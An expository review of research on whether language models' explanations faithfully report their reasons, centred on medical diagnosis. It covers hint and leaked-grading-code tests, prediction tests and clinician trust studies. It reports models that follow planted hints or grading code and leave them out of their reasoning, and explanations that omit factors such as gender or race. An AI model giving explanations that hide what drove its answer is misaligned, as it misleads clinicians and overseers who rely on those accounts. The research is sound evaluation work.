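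More sophisticated detectors still give different rates. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three of them to the same 10,276 switched answers. Keyword patterns alone gave a rate of 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases that the patterns missed raised it to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was actually a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 per cent. The choice of detector also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first under the panel to seventh under Claude.

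The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion, where the panel method found acknowledgements in 97.3 per cent of explanations and Claude found them in 53.9 per cent. Almost all the disputed explanations mentioned the professor, but Claude did not classify them as relying on his opinion. A clinical explanation could easily be disputed in the same way. If a model writes that the family doctor suspects a clot in the lung and that the fast pulse and breathlessness support this, it has mentioned the suspicion, but the symptoms seem to be its main reasons. The mention is still useful, because it prompts the reader to ask whether the model would have suggested a clot without the doctor's opinion.

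The Redwood post includes a medical example on which two AI judges disagreed. An 87-year-old woman who is mentally competent and not depressed refuses insulin. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first leaned towards offering the insulin and letting her refuse it, but its final answer was to seek a court order for a guardian, which planted grading code had marked as correct. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the chain of thought faithfully reflected the hint's influence, while the older Claude 3 Opus did not. Across the whole test, the older judge gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues published, so some of the apparent improvement since then probably comes from the change of judge.

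### Obedience and omission

A model that follows "Hint: the correct answer is B" may be doing as it is told. Afolabi and colleagues concede that this is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions. The hint was phrased as a fact and came in the same prompt as the instructions, so the model had some reason to rely on it. Wording probably matters a lot. In the Redwood tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed a wrong answer when the user only said they thought it was right, but it followed the leaked grading code much more often. The 74 to 85 per cent in the medical test is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would adopt a colleague's tentative suspicion.

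A model can be excused for following a hint in its prompt, but that doesn't make its explanation true. If the model chose B because the prompt said B was correct, then a paragraph about the patient's blood count gives the wrong reason. Leaving out the hint is reasonable when the only reader is the user who wrote it, but much less so when someone else reads the explanation, as often happens in a hospital.

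Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a more general objection. Any explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), which didn't mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. In many settings, replacing those chains of thought with three dots changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so at least some of the text had contributed to the answer despite omitting the hint.

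The researchers also sampled each explanation many times, reasoning that a model that left out the hint only for lack of space would mention it in some of the samples. With a professor's hint, one model had a close to 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

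The 90 per cent figure is possible even if most explanations leave out the hint. If each explanation had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 per cent. A doctor normally reads only one explanation, which would leave out the hint 87 per cent of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint does not make the rest of an explanation false, since the symptoms it cites may have mattered too. But the test keeps only cases in which the answer changed when the hint was added. Unless the answer changed by chance, an explanation that omits the hint leaves out something that changed the model's answer. That is a serious omission for a doctor deciding whether to rely on the answer.

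Acknowledging the hint did not stop Claude from following it. In the medical test, it chose the wrong hinted answer in 80.4 per cent of the cases where it mentioned the hint and 79.6 per cent of those where it didn't. Afolabi and colleagues rightly conclude that acknowledgement alone does not make a model robust, but a cue test of explanations doesn't measure robustness. Acknowledgement helps the reader, because a doctor who learns that the answer came from a hint can check the hint. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations gave her no reason to do so.

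### A suspected diagnosis in the notes

In real medical records, cues come from referral letters that name a suspected diagnosis, triage notes, and the opinions of whoever saw the patient last, rather than from lines that begin with "Hint". No published study seems to have planted a referring doctor's suspicion in a patient's record and counted how many explanations mentioned it, though several come close to doing one or the other.

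*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) measured how much misleading material can affect a diagnosis. The researchers chose a wrong diagnosis for each of 318 cases and inserted evidence that supported it. The stronger versions of this evidence reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. The models' extra confidence in the wrong diagnosis persisted even after they received all the original evidence.

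Patients can also supply the cue. Physicians who reviewed model replies for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a question assumed a particular diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the models discussed that diagnosis without first asking about the patient's other symptoms.

The best evidence on whether explanations mention this sort of cue comes from outside medicine. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's leanings, for example that the user was politically conservative. The information appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently retrieved. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

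For answers that matched the user's leaning, the researchers then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from retrieved material, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also did so less often when they had to infer the leaning. Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers matched the cue in every condition, so the difference wasn't simply due to models following retrieved cues much less. But each question had two sides, so some answers may have matched the cue by chance, with no tailoring to disclose.

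A referring doctor's suspicion would often reach a clinical model in the least favourable of these forms, because the software retrieves the record and the suspicion may be only implicit in it, as when someone has ordered a scan of the lung arteries. Gema and colleagues give hospitals good reason to test such cues separately, because a model that reliably acknowledges what the doctor types may not acknowledge information retrieved from the file.

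Such a test would need both correct and incorrect suspicions, and several runs of each record with and without them. It would also have to treat the suspicion differently from a planted answer key, because the referring doctor has examined the patient and her opinion is real evidence. A model is not wrong to give it some weight. The explanation still needs to mention it, because the doctor reading it may want to know whether the model reached the referring doctor's conclusion independently or just repeated it.

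## Testing an explanation by using it to predict the model

A prediction test measures how well an observer can predict a model's answers to similar cases, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If a doctor reads that the model diagnosed heart disease mainly because the patient was 65, she should expect a different answer for a 45-year-old with the same results. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has misled her. The tester compares the model's answers for two complete cases, so she doesn't have to plant a hint or delete a finding.

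### The worry that other tests will stop working

A cue test works only if the model sometimes follows the cues. If a model ignores all 100 wrong hints, the tester has no switched answers to examine and can't tell whether its explanations are faithful. Tests that look for reasoning errors also have less to examine as models improve and make fewer errors. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem" and propose the prediction test as a way around it. Even a very capable model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes, so the tester will always have something to predict.

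In an online summary of the same work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues go further, writing that the cue method "no longer works" and citing Anthropic's decision to retire it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That seems premature, because in the Redwood experiments all thirty models still sometimes followed wrong hints, and three commercial models followed most of the wrong hints in medical exam questions. The objection is more convincing as a point about sample size, since a model that follows 3 wrong hints in 100 leaves the tester with only three explanations to judge, all from rather unusual cases.

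### Predicting the answer for a neighbouring patient

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), three covered income, bank marketing and employees leaving their jobs, and the last consisted of moral dilemmas about driverless cars. In the first six, each case was a row in a table. The researchers turned each row into a short written description and grouped numbers into bands, such as "between 40 and 50 years old".

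The model under test, called the reference model, reads one description and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. The researchers randomize whether the answer or the explanation comes first, because they want to know whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning, not whether writing it helped produce the answer.

The researchers then choose a neighbour, another row from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features. The neighbour's combination of features therefore occurs in the data, whereas editing one fact at a time can produce impossible patients. When the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' method on the breast cancer data, it generated a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

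Next, a second language model, the predictor, receives the first patient, the reference model's answer and the neighbour. It predicts the reference model's answer for the neighbour twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the researchers compare both predictions with the reference model's actual answer. They use five predictors and 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 pairs in all.

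One of the printed pairs starts with the man between 40 and 50 who has a flat ST segment. The reference model clears him, and its five main reasons are the type of chest pain, no angina on exercise, normal blood pressure, normal cholesterol and normal blood sugar. The other patient in the pair has high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol but is otherwise the same. Two of the five reasons therefore don't apply to him, but the first one listed, the type of chest pain, still does. The predictor has to judge whether the two differences are enough to change the model's answer.

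The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_without is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation, and A_with is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, errors fall from 30 to 21, so the explanations remove 30 per cent of them. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

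The score is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 15 predictions and made 6 others wrong. Dividing by the remaining errors also makes small improvements look large when the predictors were already accurate. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives an NSG of 0.30 too, though it adds only three correct predictions in 100.

### What the explanations added

Explanations from all 18 reference models improved the predictions, with NSGs from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows five of the models.

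| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Every predictor wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, more capable models did not reliably explain themselves better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Letting GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little difference.

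The last column counts explanations after which all five predictors were wrong, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. An explanation counts even if all five predictors were also wrong without it, so these explanations did not necessarily cause all of the errors.

In some cases the explanation was clearly at fault. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a driverless car hit a barrier, killing the four men inside, and swerving into four women crossing on a red signal. It chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, and neither model gave gender as a reason.

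Another case shows a drawback of changing two features at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted that a divorced Black woman with the same job did not. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that affected the prediction, but this comparison can't show whether that was race, marital status or both.

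Some switches may also be due to chance, because each reference model answered each question only once. To measure this, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always named the model's most frequent answer. It would have scored 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so inconsistent answers explain less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

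### Heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer

The average NSG across all the models was highest for diabetes, at 42.8 per cent, and lowest for the driverless-car dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, with heart disease and breast cancer in between. The datasets also differ in difficulty and number of features, so these figures don't show that anything about diabetes itself makes models explain it better.

For breast cancer, the explanations were especially unreliable about radiotherapy. When two patients differed in whether they had received it, the explanation was 1.83 times as likely to leave every predictor wrong. Tumour grade, which had the most influence on the models' answers, caused no such problem. One possible reason is that radiotherapy lowers the risk of recurrence, but doctors tend to give it to patients at higher risk. A model could therefore treat it as a sign of either lower or higher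 risk, and a doctor who saw "radiation therapy" in a list of important factors would not know which.

The models were poor at the medical tasks. Their heart disease answers were right only 48 to 61 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. An explanation can help an observer predict a wrong diagnosis just as well as a right one, so a high NSG is no reason to trust the diagnosis.

The same caution applies to models' stated confidence. Explanations given with high confidence improved the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for those given with low confidence. But across the six datasets with known answers, high-confidence answers were right 57 per cent of the time and low-confidence answers 68 per cent. Models rarely expressed low confidence, so the 68 per cent figure comes from an unusual group of cases. Still, a doctor who assumed that high confidence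 meant a more reliable diagnosis would have been wrong here.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor just by discussing the case sensibly. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, even when the replacements came from stronger models. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. By topic, it was 4.0 points for heart disease and 4.6 for breast cancer, but only 0.9 for the driverless-car dilemmas.

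One example from the employee data shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new member of a sales team would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. The models also made a prediction about a similar employee who had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would not leave soon, while Claude still predicted a departure. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that model's explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

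Such cases are the exception, however. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations, so the other models' explanations provided 88 per cent of the benefit. For the other model families, the figure was between 91 and 95 per cent. Presumably different models weigh the same facts in similar ways, so one model can often guess another's reasons.

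Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes of answer. In pairs where the reference model kept its answer, they wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 per cent with it. Telling them that the model usually keeps its answer might have produced some of the same gain.

The small remaining advantage is consistent, and Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge. Some models may have benefited from their hidden reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models have none and still showed a slight advantage for their own explanations. This fits the introspection experiments, in which models had a little information about themselves that outsiders lacked. A model could have learned about its own behaviour during training, so the advantage doesn't require it to observe its own computation.

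Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar split between general and model-specific information. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Showing GPT-5 mini a model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by 3 to 4. Chains of thought from Llama 3 added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

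Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose finished explanations helped predictors more than their reasoning did. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Reasoning about a passage can turn up facts that also answer the second question. In the patient data, the predictor already has all the facts and needs to know which ones affected the model's answer. The Qwen explanations listed these in about a fifth as many words as the reasoning.

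### Asking a model what would change its answer

Instead of guessing, a doctor could ask the model what would have to be different for its answer to change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on such explanations, called self-generated counterfactuals. Their heart disease task described patients only by age, sex, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol, with a limited set of values for each. This gave 1,936 possible patients, few enough for the researchers to get each model's answer for every one and so know exactly which changes would alter it.

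They measured the size of a change by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging over the four features. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a man of 65 with a blood pressure of 140 and cholesterol of 240, and would clear him if his blood pressure were 120. Blood pressure ranges from 110 to 180 in this dataset, so the size of this change is ¼ × 20/70, or about 0.07. If the model instead gave the example of a man of 30 with a blood pressure of 110 and cholesterol of 150, the size would be ¼ × (35/50 + 30/70 + 90/150), or about 0.43. The diagnosis would almost certainly change, but the doctor would learn very little from that example.

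When the researchers asked the models for any change that would alter the answer, the suggested changes worked 91 to 100 per cent of the time for heart disease, but they were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the change needed by an average of 0.50, which is half the greatest possible distance between two patients.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, the models usually suggested changes that were too small instead. Only 19 to 34 per cent of their suggestions altered the answer, and no model found the smallest effective change more than 19 per cent of the time. The man's doctor might read that the model would have cleared him at a blood pressure of 130, when it would still have diagnosed heart disease.

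In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four records in all 1,000 trials, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures, at least for the best models. The reasoning of one DeepSeek model suggests another cause. In 30 examples from a house-price task, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

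These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The result is compatible with the favourable one from the prediction tests, which mostly used broad bands such as "high blood pressure". An explanation can correctly convey that blood pressure matters even if the model can't state its threshold accurately. A doctor with access to the model shouldn't rely on the stated threshold anyway, since she can test it by changing the blood pressure reading and running the case again.

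### From tidy tables to patients

The patients in the prediction test had between 8 and 13 recorded features, and the model chose between two possible answers. A real record is much longer, and a doctor may want a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. When Mayne and colleagues tried written questions about social stereotypes, the NSG was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent on the main datasets. The sensitive subject may explain the drop as much as the format does, because the NSG was also low on the driverless-car dilemmas.

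*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) extended prediction tests to open-ended replies. Its automated system looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to see what affects it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

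The researchers then gave a predictor the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools it was given for reading the model's internal activity improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Reading a model's internals is therefore not yet an easy substitute for its explanations, though the study tested odd behaviours in ordinary conversations rather than diagnoses.

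The predictors in all of these results were language models. Mayne and colleagues' medical prompts described the reference model as a doctor. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 percentage points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 to 12. The stronger two made fewer errors to begin with, but explanations removed a smaller share of those errors, about a quarter compared with about a third for the others. The test may therefore also have a vanishing signal problem, with explanations helping less as predictors improve.

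A cardiologist might gain less because she could already predict many of the answers, or she might read her own medical knowledge into the explanation and do worse. In an earlier study, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants predicted answers from some of GPT-4's explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive, but nobody seems to have run the test with clinicians and patients' records.

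If a cardiologist did as well as the average predictor, GPT-5.2's explanations would reduce her mistakes in predicting the model from about 27 to 18 in every 100 similar patients. That is a useful improvement, but she couldn't tell which 18 predictions were wrong. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases.

### Why the removal and cue results look worse

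In removal tests, deleting a cited fact usually left the answer unchanged, and in cue tests, explanations often omitted the hint that had changed the answer. Both findings are compatible with the prediction results because the three tests require different things of an explanation.

For the patient whose ECG and troponin each point to a heart attack, an explanation that cites both fails a removal test that deletes one at a time. But it would help a predictor foresee that the model will rule out a heart attack in a neighbour whose ECG and troponin are both normal. Mayne and colleagues' pairs can differ in two features, so they can include such neighbours. The explanation could mislead the predictor about a neighbour with only one normal result, because it omits that either finding alone would have been enough.

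Cue tests concentrate on cases where something other than the medical facts, such as a remark in the referral letter, changed the answer. In the prediction test, the model sees only ordinary features such as age and chest pain, and a sensible guess about what mattered is often right. This is why other models could supply most of the useful information. A sensible guess is much less likely to include a remark in a referral letter.

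An explanation can do well on a prediction test even if it never mentions that the model tends to follow other people's opinions. If every patient in the test arrives without a referral letter, or with the same one, the letter can't account for any difference between the model's answers, so leaving it out of the explanation doesn't make the predictions less accurate. To detect that kind of omission, a hospital would have to test the explanation on pairs of patients whose records differ only in what the referring doctor suspected.

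## What clinicians and patients do with an explanation

An explanation affects a patient by changing what somebody decides. The model's reasons make a doctor trust its answer more or less, which influences whether she accepts or overrules it. Following AI advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or automation bias. For example, a persuasive explanation about the ST segment can lead her to accept a wrong diagnosis of heart disease. She can also reject a correct diagnosis because the model's reason looks foolish.

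Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians judge cases from text or images instead of seeing live patients. The researchers usually recorded whether the AI's advice was right, and sometimes whether its explanation was medically sound, but rarely whether the explanation gave the model's real reasons.

### What clinicians report about their trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five of them and made no difference in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians.

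Trusting advice more is an improvement only if the advice is sound. In one of the reviewed studies, 41 doctors and pharmacists checked chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews, the same team found that clinicians often skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant. Others misunderstood the explanations or searched them for support for what they already believed.

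A more detailed explanation does not necessarily increase trust. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found no significant difference in clinicians' reported trust between versions of a system that gave more or less detailed explanations. Reported trust rose after clinicians used any of the versions, so experience with the system may have mattered more than the explanations.

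Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a screening tool. The psychologists first worked out what the output meant, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided how much to rely on it. They were willing to use it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview. Lists of factors for and against each prediction increased their trust because the lists resembled clinical reasoning, which made them plausible but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its predictions.

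Reported trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. To find out how explanations affect behaviour, researchers have to give clinicians some wrong advice and see whether they follow it.

### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

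Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

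The clinicians judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0 per cent of the time. In six other cases they also saw a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these cases, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0 per cent baseline, in percentage points.

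| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, which shows in bone density, but presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of the model's heat maps, which highlights the bones but not the lungs, where pneumonia occurs. The map was therefore a fairly accurate guide to what the model used, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

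The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight further loss to a recovery of more than half the points lost. The result is strong evidence that biased advice misleads clinicians and that heat maps do not reliably correct the problem, but weaker evidence that heat maps do not help at all.

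This matters to the case for faithful explanations because it shows that an explanation can reveal what a model is relying on and still fail. The study does not establish why. Some clinicians may have ignored the maps, as in the chemotherapy interviews. Others may have noticed the highlighted bones without realising that the model was responding to age. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heat map makes this hard because it can only mark parts of the image, such as a collarbone, and can't include the words "this patient is over 80". A sentence that mentioned age might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test one.

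Heat maps also seem to add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

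### Fluent text and wrong advice

Explanations in ordinary language are easier to understand than heat maps, and this turned out to be a risk for people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 lay people looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in its summary, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that the final version appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026.

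Each person judged 12 images, with and without help from an AI that was right on 10 and wrong on 2. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of help. Everyone saw the AI's prediction. One group saw only that and its confidence level, while the other three groups also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. The table shows how much accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

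| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The raw difference was 6.5 points (−21.1 versus −14.6). After adjusting for age, experience and other factors, Xu and colleagues estimated it at 4.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

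Overall, people with written explanations still improved the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was right five times out of six. Written explanations added 4.8 points compared with the bare prediction when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other models, written explanations would produce more correct answers than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Below about 61 per cent, people would do better with no AI than with AI and written explanations. These thresholds treat all errors alike, although mistaking a melanoma for a mole is usually much worse than the reverse.

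The text came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can process images. A separate image classifier had made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for them. It could not report the classifier's internal process, so the experiment measured the effect of a plausible justification for another system's decision. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, so a lay reader would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

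Xu and colleagues report that the texts rarely invented clinical signs and more often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. They also say their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might mislead fewer people.

Medical training does not remove the problem. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students, who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, judged 80 images each. They had help from an AI that was right on 70 per cent of the images. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a sentence or two of text, and 20 with both. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

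Three radiologists also rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, which Kayser and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation scored relatively well, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with it than when they had no explanation. Accurate facts can therefore make a wrong conclusion more dangerous. Participants did worse with a heat map than with no explanation when the map's quality did not match the answer's, for example when a poor map accompanied a correct diagnosis.

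Participants nevertheless liked the text best. They thought the model was 17 per cent less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same classifier made the predictions in both conditions. A hospital that chose an explanation format based on its doctors' preferences could easily pick the one that misled them most.

### Physicians on a harder task

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed in their three most likely diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with the prediction. The researchers conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

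Much of this result has a simpler explanation. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those images could fall by at most about 11.5 points, which is less than lay people lost in any of the four conditions. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy, even though she had followed bad advice.

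A better comparison is with the study's 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. The students appeared more deferential, which supports the idea that expertise helps. However, the measure of deference has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5 per cent chance of getting each case right would get two such cases wrong, and so count as deferential, 78 per cent of the time.

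The same problem affects a finding about lay people. Before they saw the AI's advice, those classed as deferential were 65.8 per cent accurate and the others 72.5 per cent. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes the lead author as saying that the people who could benefit most are often the most likely to be led astray. That may be true, but people who are bad at recognising melanoma would also be more likely to miss both images without the AI's help.

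Zewe also reports that the physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7 points when they saw written explanations, though the difference was not statistically significant. But physicians who read the explanations were better at judging when they were likely to be right, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI.

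### Seeing the AI's answer first

A doctor may be harder to mislead if she forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning when participants saw the advice. Some gave a diagnosis, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The others saw the advice from the start, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

Seeing the advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but it did seem to increase deference. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was on average 8.4 points higher, although this was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points, occurred with written explanations. The researchers treat this as a warning that even physicians can become over-reliant, and Columbia DBMI describes it as the weak point in physicians'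 resistance.

The evidence for that weak point is thin. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of explanation and order, so each group had about 19 people, and a difference of 19 percentage points is only three or four of them. The difference also depends on the same doubtful measure of deference.

Other research gives some support to making people think first. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whose participants often followed wrong suggestions unless the software included "cognitive forcing" features, which prompt a deliberate review. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped most when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis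 and made little difference afterward.

These findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, because it would then help doctors more when it is right and hurt their decisions more when it is wrong. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first is a sensible precaution where the model's errors are common or harmful, but it may also reduce the benefit of good advice.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

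The most favourable result comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old model. The three kinds were a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

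Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The short answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Step-by-step explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 points more than the short answer did, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

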